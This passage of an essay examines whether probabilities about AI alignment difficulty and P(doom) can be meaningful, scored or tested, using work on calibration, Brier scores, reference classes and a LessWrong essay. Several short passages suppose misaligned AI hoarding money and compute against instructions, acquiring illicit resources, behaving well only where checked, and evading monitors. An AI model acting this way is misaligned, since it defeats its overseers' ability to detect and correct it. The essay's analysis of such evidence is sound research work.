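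P versus NP is an example of such a question that is still open. Aaronson and another computer scientist, Lance Fortnow, both believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. They disagree about when anyone will prove it. In late November 2026 Aaronson wrote that he could now "feel in my bones" that a proof was not far off, partly because AI had just proved that ω is greater than 2, which he had never expected to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. Eight days later Fortnow wrote, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), that he did not expect a proof in his lifetime from people or machines. A proof has to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible setting of a neural network, and he sees no good approach to that. One reader objected that AI may soon do centuries' worth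 of mathematics in months, so Fortnow is in effect confident that people would have failed for centuries. Because Fortnow's forecast covers the rest of his life, it can't be confirmed while he is alive, though a proof could refute it sooner.

Forecasts of dates can also be right for the wrong reason. Gasarch has graded his own predictions about the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to solve certain puzzles even approximately. In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, which was wrong, and in 2016 he expected one by 2026, which was right. In January 2026 he expected one by 2046, and the proof came seven months later. He counts that last forecast as literally right but really wrong, because he had been thinking of ten to twenty years. The deadline captured only part of what he believed, and a single probability for solving alignment by 2035 could leave out part of a forecaster's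 view in the same way.

### What the long waits show

These cases support the meaning claim rather well. It would be strange to hold that Riemann's "very probable" was meaningless for 167 years and gained a meaning in November 2026, or that Aaronson and Fortnow mean nothing when they say that P probably differs from NP. People also had credences about the seeds, which are an ordinary historical fact. That case avoids a possible objection to the mathematical ones, which is that the usual laws of probability require certainty about every mathematical truth, so Riemann's hesitation violated them.

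They also support the scoring claim, up to a point. We can still score a forecast when the answer comes only once and late. Someone who was 80% sure of the joke about the raise gets 0.64, even though the man who was supposed to have made it is dead. The scores were possible because people could check the answers without trusting anybody. The proof or the generator was hard to find, but once someone had found it, others could run the same code to confirm it.

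Nobody has a check like that for alignment. A company's assurance that its AI is safe is more like the story about Solinas, which was false even though it came from people in a position to know. A mathematical proof could in principle cover every occasion at once, as Alpöge's covers every zero, but somebody would first have to state what the system should do in terms a computer could check. Fortnow's account of P versus NP shows a risk in that step. P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or P could differ from NP while existing software handles every case anyone cares about. A theorem about alignment might likewise be correct without reducing the practical worry.

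The other difference is that Riemann could put his hypothesis aside unproven, whereas developers have to decide whether to build the next system even if they don't know how hard alignment is.

### The argument from rival models

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, makes a more radical complaint about the evidence. It accepts that people can have credences about such events, but it calls a probability canonical only if it stays about the same across all reasonable scientific frameworks, given the evidence. The chance that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth is canonical, because everyone uses the same mechanics and each new observation of the orbit brings their estimates closer together. The essay argues that the chance that AI will destroy humanity is not canonical, because rival views of AI predict the same observations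 until the catastrophe.

Under Bayes' rule, the odds that alignment is hard after seeing some evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if alignment is hard, divided by its probability if alignment is easy. Suppose that a pessimist is 90% sure that alignment is hard (odds of 9 to 1), an optimist is 10% sure (1 to 9), and the evidence is a year in which AI systems cause no disaster. Suppose also that such a year is certain if alignment is easy. The ratio is then 0.99 if the year is 99% likely when alignment is hard, and 0.5 if it is 50% likely.

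| | Credence that alignment is hard | After ten quiet years at 0.99 | After ten quiet years at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 90% | 89% | 0.9% |
| Optimist | 10% | 9% | 0.01% |

With a ratio of 0.5, the evidence far outweighs both people's starting opinions, but with a ratio of 0.99, ten years of evidence barely changes them.

Averaging over many models would not necessarily bring the two closer, because, according to the essay, the average depends on which models a framework treats as simple. In one standard method of favouring simple theories, each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its starting probability, so a difference of ten bits changes it by a factor of 1,024. Suppose the alarming models put the risk of catastrophe at 80% and the reassuring ones put it at 5%. Given the same evidence, a person whose concepts make the alarming models ten bits shorter will get an average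 of 79.9%, while a person whose concepts make the reassuring ones ten bits shorter will get 5.1%.

The essay's two frameworks come from Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom has compared building AGI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and Yudkowsky answered with a parable about an asteroid that people welcome because it might make them immortal. If a new model finds many security flaws, according to the essay, someone with Yudkowsky's outlook may conclude that AI capabilities are growing faster than our ability to control them, while someone with Bostrom's may see a warning that will prompt regulators to act. If both start at 50% and treat the discovery as 2 to 1 evidence in opposite directions, they end up at 67% and 33%.

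This part of the argument doesn't fit well with the rest. If the event moves people that far, its likelihood ratio is not near 1 for either man, and they disagree about what the event indicates. The ten-bit gap is also made up, as any such figure would be, because nobody has written either man's outlook as a computer program. The essay says that its versions of them are hypothetical, and notes that Bostrom works through risks from 1% to 99% without defending any one figure.

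The essay also makes the stronger claim that even a thousand years of safe AI would not override people's starting opinions. A yearly ratio near 1 is not nearly enough for that. At 0.99 a year, a thousand quiet years would take the pessimist from 90% to 0.04%. The claim holds only if the yearly ratios approach 1 so quickly that their product never gets small, so the pessimist must expect misaligned AI to behave safely for centuries. Few pessimists seem to believe that. One who thinks that hard alignment would bring a 50% chance of disaster within twenty years should drop from 90% to 82% after twenty quiet ones, which is a real change but a slow one for anyone who has to make decisions in the meantime.

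### Loss that has to be permanent

The second part of the essay is about how to define the event. People often define an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, meaning that after some point recovery never happens. Nobody can confirm this by observation, because recovery could always begin later. The essay argues that any program that sorts possible futures into "doom" and "not doom" must decide after reading a finite part of each, so it will misclassify some of them. A simple definition may pick out the wrong event, but making it more complicated brings in more of its author's framework.

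One possible way round this, which Greaves discusses in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, is to define the catastrophe *ex ante*, by how much expected value or potential the world loses when it happens, rather than by how things eventually turn out. Nobody would then have to wait forever for an answer. But this definition needs probabilities of its own, and Greaves asks what kind they should be. People who disagree about the future could therefore still disagree about whether the catastrophe had happened.

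The difficulty applies to "permanent" but to little else. "No human being is alive on 1 January 2100" has a date, and so does the proposition about an AI researcher by 2035. The lack of a general sorting program also does not rule out settling individual cases. P ≠ NP has a similar logical form, since it says that every fast algorithm fails on some problem. Running algorithms could never establish that, but a proof could. Similarly, people can be very sure that extinction is permanent without watching forever, because they know how humans reproduce.

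### The planet that had never seen a meteor

A commenter on the essay imagined an Earth-sized planet that no meteor has ever hit. Its intelligent inhabitants see through their telescopes that a meteor the size of the Moon is heading straight for them. The commenter thought it would be crazy for them to call the probability of extinction unknowable, because they know enough physics and geology to work out roughly what will happen. People who argue about AI also rely on models of algorithms, economics and politics, and there is plenty of everyday evidence about all three.

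The author agreed about the meteor. Its arrival would be unprecedented, but the inhabitants all accept the same mechanics, so they learn more about the impact from each new observation. With AI, the author said, the mechanism is in dispute, and more data helps only if the rival mechanisms would produce different data. The commenter had also imagined an ideal reasoner who could simulate a million civilizations atom by atom. The author answered that unlimited computing power doesn't supply missing evidence, and that somebody would still have to decide which arrangements of atoms count as doom.

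This is a good answer, but it abandons part of the claim in the essay's title. The meteor is completely unprecedented, yet its probability is canonical. That depends on whether the available evidence is enough to distinguish between the rival mechanisms, which no theorem can settle in advance.

### Whether experiments can tell the views apart

Some evidence about alignment has clearly changed people's estimates. Hubinger, for example, cut his estimate of the risk from pretraining alone, from 5–10% to 1–5%. Comparing the lower ends of these ranges and then the upper ends gives likelihood ratios of about 0.2 and 0.5, so he must have thought the larger models' clean record two to five times as likely if pretraining was safe as if it was not. Both ratios are far from 0.99, which would have left his estimate almost unchanged. But they are inferred from his change of mind, so they show how one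 informed person read the evidence and don't independently measure its strength.

An experiment can do the same if both sides say beforehand what they expect. Suppose researchers train a contained model on long business tasks and watch whether it starts to hoard money and computing power against instructions. Hoarding has a 60% chance under the pessimist's theory and a 5% chance under the optimist's. If the model hoards, the likelihood ratio is 12, and the optimist's probability that the pessimist's theory is right rises from 10% to 57%. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.42, and the pessimist's probability falls from 90% to 79%. The essay recommends something similar, with rivals agreeing in advance on warning signs, such as an AI acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources by itself, and on which way each sign would count.

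How much a clean result should change someone's mind depends on how often the monitors catch misaligned models. If they never flag an aligned model and catch a misaligned one 90% of the time, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 and lowers a 90% probability that a particular model is misaligned to 47%. If they catch a misaligned model only 20% of the time, the ratio is 0.8 and the probability falls only to 88%. As oversight gets harder, good behaviour becomes more like the uninformative evidence that the essay describes, but catching a model misbehaving remains equally strong evidence of misalignment.

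The essay comes closest to being right about the step from systems that people can contain to systems that they can't. Some pessimists think serious trouble begins only when an AI could win a struggle against its developers. Both they and the optimists expect weaker systems to mostly behave well, so results from those systems will have likelihood ratios close to 1 between the two views, however many experiments researchers run.

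## What one outcome can show

If the proposition about 2035 resolves and nobody disputes the answer, everyone who gave a credence will have one result. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) includes a similar case. In May 2011, three days after announcing that American troops had raided a compound and killed Osama bin Laden, President Obama said it had been "a 55/45 situation", because nobody could say for certain that bin Laden was there. Bin Laden's whereabouts were already a fact, like the answer to a quiz question, and he was there. Dawid asks whether events justified the 55% in any sense.

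Obama's estimate of 55% gets a Brier score of about 0.20. An adviser who had said 90% would get 0.01, and one who had said 30% would get 0.49. These scores rank the three people, but they don't show whether 55% was sensible given the intelligence, or whether Obama was well calibrated.

### How many answers calibration needs

A hit rate is the share of someone's answers at a given credence that turn out right. Suppose the answers someone gives 90% credence are right 90% of the time in the long run, independently of each other. Over n answers, luck typically moves the hit rate by roughly its standard error, √(0.9 × 0.1 / n), which is 6 percentage points for 25 answers and 3 points for 100.

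An overconfident person who says 90% but is right only 80% of the time has a standard error of 8 points on 25 questions and 4 points on 100. On 25 questions, the careful person will typically get between 84% and 96% right and the overconfident one between 72% and 88%, so a result of 86% could easily belong to either. On 100 questions, the ranges are 87–93% and 76–84%, which don't overlap.

With one question the formula gives 30 points, but the hit rate can only be 0% or 100%, even for a perfectly calibrated person. Dawid criticizes three researchers for overlooking this in a paper on predicting violence. They imagined a player who wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond, and calculated that he should win 74–76% of 10,000 deals. For a single deal they got a range of 12–99%. Dawid replies that no such range is a useful description, because the success rate on one deal is 0% with probability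 25% and 100% with probability 75%.

By one estimate, it takes about 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from people who made some lucky guesses. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) defines skill partly as consistency across many questions. But even 100 may not be enough. *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* describes a simulation by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, in which a perfect forecaster, who knows the true probability of every event, competes against others whose forecasts contain random errors. With 100 independent questions, a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time. In a tournament of 50 questions, someone whose forecasts were off by 6.5 points on average beat the perfect forecaster about 24% of the time.

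Presidential elections are a real example of a subject with very few questions. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) compared a forecaster who picks the winner 75% of the time with a pundit who tosses a coin. The forecaster needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of being ahead. A forecaster who is right 55% of the time needs 559 elections, or 2,236 years, for the same chance.

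A 95% chance is a demanding standard, though. Someone choosing an adviser now only needs to know which of the two is more likely to be better. After a single election, the 75% forecaster has a 37.5% chance of being ahead of the pundit, a 12.5% chance of being behind, and a 50% chance of being level. So if one of them is ahead, it is three times as likely to be the forecaster.

### One answer as evidence between rivals

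The same reasoning applies to credences. If one person gave a proposition 90% and another gave it 10%, and it turns out true, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9 in favour of the first person's view. Anyone who had thought the two views equally plausible should now be 90% confident in the first. But someone who had given the first view only a 1% chance of being the better one should raise that to about 8%.

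The ratio can be much smaller. If the two credences are 10% and 20% and the proposition turns out false, the ratio is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 in favour of the 10% credence. It would take nineteen such results in a row to match the factor of 9.

| Credences compared | If the proposition is true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 90% | 9 in favour of 90% | 9 in favour of 10% |
| 10% and 20% | 2 in favour of 20% | 1.125 in favour of 10% |
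| 40% (Carlsmith) and 95% (Soares) | 2.4 in favour of Soares | 12 in favour of Carlsmith |
| 40% (Carlsmith) and 58% (superforecasters) | 1.45 in favour of the superforecasters | 1.43 in favour of Carlsmith |

The last two rows use the credences that people gave to Carlsmith's premise about alignment difficulty. Comparing these credences requires that everyone understood the premise in the same way, which was only roughly true. If the premise turned out false, that would be strong evidence for Carlsmith's view over Soares's. But learning whether the premise is true would hardly help anyone choose between Carlsmith's view and the superforecasters'.

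Scoring forecasts on a single outcome also rewards boldness. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) imagines six people forecasting a football match between Brazil and Ghana. Brazil wins, and the person who was certain of it gets the best score, whether that certainty came from careful study or patriotism. MacKay himself won his mathematics department's first football forecasting tournament with back-of-the-envelope estimates, then did much worse once his colleagues started using data.

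He warns against giving the whole prize to the winner, because someone who believes Brazil has a 55% chance may then do best by announcing 100%. The Brier score encourages honesty only if the reward is proportional to the score. Reputations in the argument about AI may not be earned that way. If people mostly remember whoever was most confident and right, forecasters who want fame have a reason to exaggerate.

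The choice of scoring rule can also affect which forecaster does better when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose that Anthropic's optimistic scenario turns out to be true. One forecaster had given 50% to the optimistic scenario, 30% to the intermediate one and 20% to the pessimistic one, while another had given them 55%, 45% and 0%. These numbers come from two of MacKay's football forecasters. The first forecaster has the better Brier score (here half the sum of the squared errors, so lower is better), 0.19 to 0.20, although the second gave the truth a higher probability. The second has the better log score, which depends only on the probability given to what happened. For a true-or-false proposition, the two rules always rank forecasters the same way.

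### The "Not Even Wrong" argument

The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* takes its standard for a good probability from John Graunt, a London merchant. In 1662 Graunt used parish death records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in London died before the age of six. If he had doubled the figure, the records would have shown that it was wrong. The essay argues that no outcome could show that a P(doom) of 30% is wrong, and that we learn nothing about the world from a claim that can't be wrong about it.

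One child's fate could hardly refute Graunt's figure, just as one answer could hardly refute one of Paul's trivia credences. The parish records could refute a wrong figure only because they covered many children. If the true share had been 72%, a count of 36 deaths among 100 children would have been eight standard errors too low. P(doom) can't be tested this way because there is only one case to count.

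Shafer's *Testing by betting* (2021) proposes a way to measure how strongly one outcome counts against a forecast. Before anyone knows the outcome, a doubter makes an imaginary bet at the forecaster's odds. The factor by which the bet multiplies the money risked measures the evidence against the forecast. Shafer suggests that a factor of 5 might merit attention, and that people might consider 100 or 1,000 conclusive.

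If a forecaster gives "alignment is hard" a 30% probability, a dollar bet on it returns $3.33 if it is true, and a dollar bet against it returns $1.43 if it is false. Neither return reaches $5, so the Cosmos Institute is right that a single outcome can't refute 30%. By this standard, it can't refute any probability between 20% and 80%, but it can refute more extreme ones. A dollar bet against a forecaster who says 1% returns $100 if the proposition is true, and a dollar bet against one who says 95% returns $20 if it is false. If doom occurred, the return would be infinite against the investor Marc Andreessen, whose P(doom) the essay gives as 0%.

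An outcome can count against a credence without refuting it, because we can still score the credence against the outcome. The essay also says that no observation or outcome could settle whether a person who says 95% or one who says 50% is right. Settling it may be too much to ask, but the outcome would still be evidence. The likelihood ratio would be 1.9 in favour of the person who said 95% if the proposition were true, and 10 in favour of the person who said 50% if it were false. A factor of 10 should at least somewhat change most people's minds about whom to trust.

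The argument is most persuasive if there is a correct probability that 30% either matches or misses. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid says that this is rarely the right way to think of a personal forecast. He prefers to treat the forecast as an estimate of the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 30% is then always wrong, by either 0.3 or 0.7, and the outcome shows by how much. This view fits alignment difficulty well if that difficulty is a settled fact, because there is then no true chance of 30% to discover.

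The essay makes a stronger point when it argues that a good score might be luck. It coins the term "Gettier probability" for a credence that is justified and fits the facts, but only by accident. One outcome can't distinguish that from good judgement, so we need to look at the forecaster's other answers.

### Judging the forecaster

Dawid's paper contains a theorem about what a record of many forecasts can show. Suppose a weather forecaster announces a probability of rain every evening, knows all the weather up to that point, and always follows the laws of probability. A critic picks out some of the days using only what people knew the evening before, such as every day with a forecast near 30%, or every Tuesday after two wet days. Dawid proved that the forecaster must be certain that, if the critic keeps picking days forever, the gap between the share of picked days that are wet and the average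 forecast for those days will shrink to zero.

If the forecast probabilities and the observed frequencies never converge, something has happened that the forecaster had given a probability of zero, which discredits the forecaster's beliefs as a whole. The test does not require each day to have a "true" probability of rain, and the days need not resemble each other. But it needs a long run of forecasts, and its result applies to the person who made them.

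Suppose that each evening a forecaster names a temperature and gives the next day a 50% chance of exceeding it, and that for years 80% of days do. The theorem implies that anyone who strictly follows the forecaster's probabilities, which already take the whole record into account, must regard the years of errors as bad luck and expect the next forecast to be fine. Dawid thought that a sensible person would change their probabilities at that point, even though this breaks the rules that produced them. In a comment published with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane asked how many errors that should take, since no finite run of them determines what happens in the long run. There is no exact answer, so even a judgement about a forecaster with thousands of results depends partly on what the critic considers too unlikely to be luck.

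A good record can also contain a very bad answer. Suppose someone gave 90% to each of 99 quiz answers, and 89 were right. The same person then gives 90% to "alignment is hard". The hit rate rises from 89.9% to 90% if that is true and falls to 89% if it is false. One extra answer can move the hit rate by at most about a point, which is much less than the standard error.

The Brier score is not much better for detecting the bad answer. Someone who believes the probability is 10% but reports 90% can expect to add 0.8² = 0.64 to their penalty on that question, which raises the average over 100 questions by only 0.0064. Luck typically moves that average by about 0.024 when every answer is 90%.

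More questions would not solve this. In his later paper, Dawid explains that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass every calibration test of this kind, their forecasts must converge in the long run. But they can still disagree about any finite number of questions, so one could say 10% about alignment and the other 90%, and both could still pass every test. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) objects to a similar inference about algorithmic risk scores. It describes as a fallacy the assumption that a fact about a group gives the probability for an individual merely because that individual belongs to the group.

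### Splitting the question

Replacing the one question about alignment with many smaller ones helps less than it seems to, because the answers depend on some of the same facts. Forecasters could be graded on their probabilities for fifty of these, such as whether AI feedback will be enough for the next model or whether interpretability tools will catch a model that lies. But if AI systems learn to behave well only where someone can check, a forecaster who didn't expect that will get many of the fifty wrong for the same reason.

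If every pair of results has correlation r, then n questions contain about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. For fifty questions and a correlation of 0.3, that is 50/15.7, or about 3. The standard error of the hit rate at 90% would be about 17 percentage points, compared with 4 for fifty independent questions.

Grimmer and colleagues show why adding questions doesn't fix this. Forecasters of presidential elections also forecast about fifty state results, but the polls may be wrong in many states for the same reason, so these results may not be independent. Within one election, the variance of a forecaster's measured accuracy is σ²(1 − r)/n + σ²r, where σ² is the variance for a single state, n is the number of states, and r is the correlation between states. Adding states shrinks only the first term. With a correlation of 0.3, even infinitely many questions would reduce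 the variance only as much as 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent ones.

Nobody has measured the correlation for questions about alignment, and 0.3 is only an illustration. If the correlation were 0.05, fifty questions would give about as much evidence as 14 independent ones. So it is better to choose questions that are as unrelated to each other as possible, though such questions may also have little to do with whether alignment is hard.

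A forecaster can also do well on the parts of a question but badly on the question as a whole. Grimmer and colleagues simulated thousands of years of elections in which one forecasting model was exactly right, and counted how long it took to show that rival forecasts were worse. For a forecast called The Cycle, this took 17 elections, or 68 years, using its probabilities for individual states, and 653 elections, or 2,612 years, using its error in predicting the national electoral vote. They point out that a forecaster can beat a rival on the average state and still do worse on the national result, because a few large and closely fought states matter most. Likewise, a forecaster could do well on 49 of the questions about alignment and be wrong about the one that determines how hard it is.

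Correlated questions also make a bad result harder to interpret. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) showed in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that people who follow the laws of probability should always expect to be well calibrated if they hear each answer before giving their next credence. Without that feedback, they should expect to be well calibrated on a set of similar questions only if they regard the answers as independent.

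Suppose, as an extreme case, that fifty propositions about alignment are either all true or all false, and that a forecaster reasonably gives each a 90% chance of being true. The forecaster then has a 90% chance of getting all fifty right and a 10% chance of getting all fifty wrong. Fifty wrong answers would amount to a single mistake, so they would not prove that the forecaster was badly overconfident, even though they might appear to. A forecaster who learned the first answer before giving the others would get the remaining 49 right, which is a good reason to let some of the questions resolve early.

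### From the record to the next forecast

A forecaster's record can still help others judge a single forecast. Dawid imagines estimating the probability that Cain, a prisoner who may get parole, will commit a violent act within two years. He argues that others have reason to care about his estimate because they can test his forecasts about many prisoners against what happened. If the forecasts pass, people can have "some limited confidence" in his number for Cain, even though nothing Cain does could confirm it.

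In *On Testing by Imaginary Betting*, Shafer describes an inference even closer to the trust claim. Someone tests a measuring instrument on known quantities, finds out how large its errors usually are, and then uses it to measure an unknown quantity. They never see the error in that last measurement, but the earlier tests justify assuming that it lies within certain limits. If a quiz-taker is like the instrument, the trivia questions are the known quantities and alignment difficulty is the unknown one.

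Shafer's principle for such predictions covers only tests similar to those the forecaster has already passed. It can apply to Dawid's prediction about Cain because Dawid can compare Cain with other prisoners. A forecaster's record may be no guide at all to very different questions.

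## Which questions alignment should be grouped with

Shafer's principle covers only similar tests, so anyone relying on a forecaster's record has to decide which questions are similar to the one about alignment. A reference class is a group of cases that people pool with a single case to estimate or check a probability, and they need different groups for estimating and for checking.

People estimate a probability by looking at similar events. An insurer, for example, estimates how likely a driver is to crash from how often similar drivers have crashed. People check the person who gives a probability by looking at similar questions that person has answered.

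The two groups may have almost nothing in common. Someone estimating how many countries the Nile crosses might count the countries along other long rivers, but knowing what the spleen filters wouldn't help. Paul's answers about the Nile and the spleen can still both count towards his calibration, because the test is of Paul, whatever the questions are about.

The argument from trivia to alignment depends on a class of questions. It requires Paul's sense of how sure he is to work in much the same way on both subjects, but it doesn't require superintelligence to resemble anything in a quiz. "Nothing like this has ever happened" is about a class of events, so it becomes an objection to the argument only if a critic adds that Paul has never answered a question like this either. The meaning claim and the Brier score of a single credence don't depend on either class.

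### One man, three probabilities

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a puzzle about gatecrashers. A thousand people attend a rodeo, but only ten paid. Ten of the thousand are Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The probability that he failed to pay is 0.99 if we group him with everyone at the rodeo, 0.1 if we group him with the scouts, and 0.33 if we group him with the Canadians.

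An old rule is to use the narrowest class that we have reliable data for. That rules out the whole crowd, but it doesn't settle whether to use the scouts or the Canadians, since neither group contains the other. The class of Canadian scouts is narrower than both, but it contains only Alfred.

Taken literally, these counts show that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, which would make eleven people if the groups didn't overlap. Only ten people paid, so someone must be in both groups, and that can only be Alfred. If eleven people had paid, the counts would no longer show whether Alfred was one of them, and the first probability would still be about 0.99. So it is worth checking whether the facts about the classes can be combined before choosing between them.

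The philosopher Alan Hájek argues that every account of probability informative enough to guide anyone has a version of this problem, not just those that define probability as a frequency. If a probability is the support that evidence gives to a claim, we have to specify which evidence. If it is the tendency of a physical set-up, we have to specify how much of the surroundings belongs to the set-up. Some accounts seem to avoid the problem. For example, if credences only have to obey the laws of probability, we never have to choose a reference class, but we can also give Alfred any probability we like. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories, because they leave it unclear why anyone should act on the probabilities.

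Hájek divides the problem in two. The metaphysical problem is what Alfred's probability really is. He thinks this problem disappears once we accept that a probability always depends on a condition. Alfred's is 0.1 given that he is a scout and 0.33 given that he is Canadian, and there is no further fact about which is his "real" probability. The epistemological problem remains, which is deciding which of these numbers to rely on when choosing whether to ask him for his ticket.

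Calling a probability a credence doesn't remove the reference class problem. Devanesan (2023) makes this point in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, against a proposal that doctors should treat probabilities about individual patients as credences. A doctor who does so still has to decide which objective facts should constrain the credence. The same applies to someone who says there is a 70% chance that alignment is hard. The claim can be meaningful even if the speaker can't justify the 70%.

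### Many predictions at once

Roth and Tolbert show that the problem gets smaller when there are many predictions. Suppose a hospital has two models that estimate each patient's chance of readmission within twelve weeks. Both models are right on average for every group the hospital has thought of checking, such as women or people over seventy, but they disagree about many individual patients. It might seem that the hospital can only choose between them arbitrarily. In fact, it can do the following:

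1. Collect all the patients for whom the two estimates differ by more than, say, 5 points.
2. Divide them into those to whom the first model gives the higher number and those to whom the second does. At least one of these groups contains half of the disputed patients or more.
3. Count how many patients in that group come back. Suppose it has 600 patients, and the first model gives them 30% on average and the second 10%. If 180 come back, the second model is wrong. If 60 come back, the first is wrong, and if 120 come back, both are. No count can fit both.
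4. Correct whichever model failed on that group, which lowers its Brier score, and start again.

A Brier score can't fall below zero, so the process has to end, and it ends only when the models nearly agree about nearly everyone. In Roth and Tolbert's example, both models start with Brier scores of at most 0.1. The hospital would need roughly 800 rounds and 34,000 data points to be 95% confident that the corrected models agree to within 5 points on 95% of patients. Recording more about each patient wouldn't increase either number.

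This result needs only a finite amount of data, whereas Dawid's convergence result needs an endless run of forecasts. The cases where the models disagree serve as the reference class, so nobody has to pick the right one in advance. But the result doesn't settle which probability is right for any single person. If two models disagreed only about Alfred, the disputed group would contain only him, and whether he paid wouldn't settle which model's probability was right.

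A very large quiz would be like the hospital case. If two people gave credences on the same 34,000 questions and often disagreed, the questions on which they differed would show that at least one of them was wrong, whether or not questions about spleens belong in the same group as questions about canals. Alignment is like Alfred's case, because a pessimist who gives 90% to "alignment is hard" and an optimist who gives it 10% disagree about only one proposition.

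They probably also disagree about many smaller questions about AI, and the answers could show that one of them was wrong about questions of that sort. The hospital can apply its corrected model to the next patient because that patient comes from the same population as the earlier ones, but nobody drew the alignment question from a population of questions about AI. Treating it as one more question of the same kind is a judgement that doesn't follow from the theorem.

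### How quizmasters choose their questions

Trivia questions don't form a natural class either, because somebody has to choose them. "Which is farther north, New York or Rome?" is a good quiz question because almost everyone gets it wrong. Hardly anyone would ask the same question about Berlin and Rome, because the answer is too easy.

Gigerenzer and colleagues suspected that this explained much of the overconfidence in earlier experiments. On their theory, people who don't know an answer rely on a cue and are about as confident as the cue is reliable. For example, a student asked which of two West German cities is larger might pick the one with a football team in the top division. When only one city of a pair had such a team, it was the larger city 91% of the time, so a student who is 91% confident in the cue is perfectly calibrated over all such pairs. But if a quizmaster takes a hundred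 of these pairs and keeps all nine that break the rule and only nine that follow it, the same student will be just as confident and get half of them right.

To test the theory, the researchers listed the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, drew 25 at random, and asked 80 students at the University of Konstanz to compare every pair, which made 300 questions. The students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. They were clearly overconfident on the general-knowledge questions but not on the city questions. When they said they were certain, they were right 72% of the time on the former and 91% on the latter. A second experiment, with 97 new students and a fresh sample of 21 cities, found overconfidence of 14 to 16 points on the chosen questions and 2 to 4 points on the random ones.

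In a 1994 study, the Swedish psychologist Peter Juslin also found almost no overconfidence on randomly sampled questions. The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky objected that random questions might simply be easier, since people are generally more overconfident on hard questions. Juslin, Winman and Olsson responded in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (2000) by reviewing 130 sets of results, 35 of them from randomly sampled questions.

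| Questions | Mean confidence | Right answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigerenzer and colleagues: 50 chosen | 66.7% | 52.9% | 13.8 points |
| Gigerenzer and colleagues: 300 random | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 points |
| Juslin and colleagues: 95 chosen sets | 73% | 64% | 9 points |
| Juslin and colleagues: 35 random sets | 73% | 72% | 1 point |

In the review, people were equally confident on chosen and randomly sampled questions, but they got fewer of the chosen ones right. To address the objection that the chosen questions were just harder, Juslin and colleagues also compared hard sets of equal difficulty, on which people got about 65% right. Overconfidence was 10 points on the chosen sets and 5 on the random ones, so difficulty seems to explain only part of the gap. The comparison is rough, because the review counted a set as chosen whenever the original study didn't describe random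 sampling, and the studies differed in other ways too.

Gigerenzer and colleagues picked 50 of the city questions to match the difficulty of the general-knowledge questions, and people were overconfident again. They took this as evidence that overconfidence depended on how the questions were selected, not on their subject. The result does suggest that questions about cities aren't special, but it can't separate the effect of selection from the effect of difficulty, because they selected the questions by difficulty.

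They also asked the students, after every 50 questions, how many they thought they had got right. On the general-knowledge questions, the students were overconfident by about 14 points, or 7 answers in 50, when they judged one answer at a time, but their estimates of the total were only about one too low. On the city questions, their estimates of the total were about nine too low. Gigerenzer and colleagues' explanation is that the students used two reference classes, judging a single answer by what they knew of German cities and their total by how they usually did in quizzes.

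Even with random sampling, somebody has to choose the class to sample from. A list of cities with more than 10,000 inhabitants would have made a different quiz. Hoffrage (2011), in *Recognition judgments and the performance of the recognition heuristic*, found that the success of another cue, picking whichever name one recognizes, depends on the size of the reference class. Hoffrage, who helped develop the original theory, also reports that one of its predictions about two randomly sampled sets failed.

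Hájek's point about probability therefore applies to calibration too. "Paul is well calibrated" is incomplete without specifying the questions. He could be well calibrated on random pairs of cities and badly overconfident on trick questions without changing how he thinks.

It is hard to say whether alignment is more like a randomly drawn question or a quiz question chosen to be hard. It was not drawn at random, and people argue about it partly because the usual cues point in different directions. That makes it more like a hard quiz question, which is a reason to expect overconfidence. But a quizmaster can pick New York and Rome only by knowing that the obvious answer is wrong, and nobody could have chosen the alignment question for that reason, because nobody knows the answer yet.

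### Candidate classes for alignment

Alignment could be grouped with large engineering projects, which tend to run late and over budget, though many still get finished. That record counts against the proposition about 2035, which has a deadline and a spending limit, but is fairly encouraging about the prospects of solving alignment eventually. The class leaves out projects that nobody started because they looked impossible, so it may make success look more common than it is. Whether alignment belongs in this class depends on whether it mainly needs work or a new idea, and people disagree about that.

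Anyone who groups alignment with the safety problems of earlier technologies will probably be more optimistic. Steam boilers exploded and early airliners crashed, and engineers made both far safer by studying the accidents. Garriga-Alonso could accept this comparison, but Yudkowsky would reject it because he thinks the first serious failure could kill everyone. We would have to show that he is wrong about that before using the comparison as evidence against him.

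Open research problems look much less encouraging, since the Riemann hypothesis went unproved from 1859 until November 2026. But this class has the same fault as the general-knowledge quiz. Problems become famous by staying unsolved, so a list of famous ones leaves out nearly everything that researchers solved within a year or two. The answer also depends heavily on the date, because someone estimating in 2020 how long open problems in mathematics would last had no examples of AI solving famous ones, while someone estimating now has several. It is also unclear whether alignment is like a conjecture, which a proof would settle.

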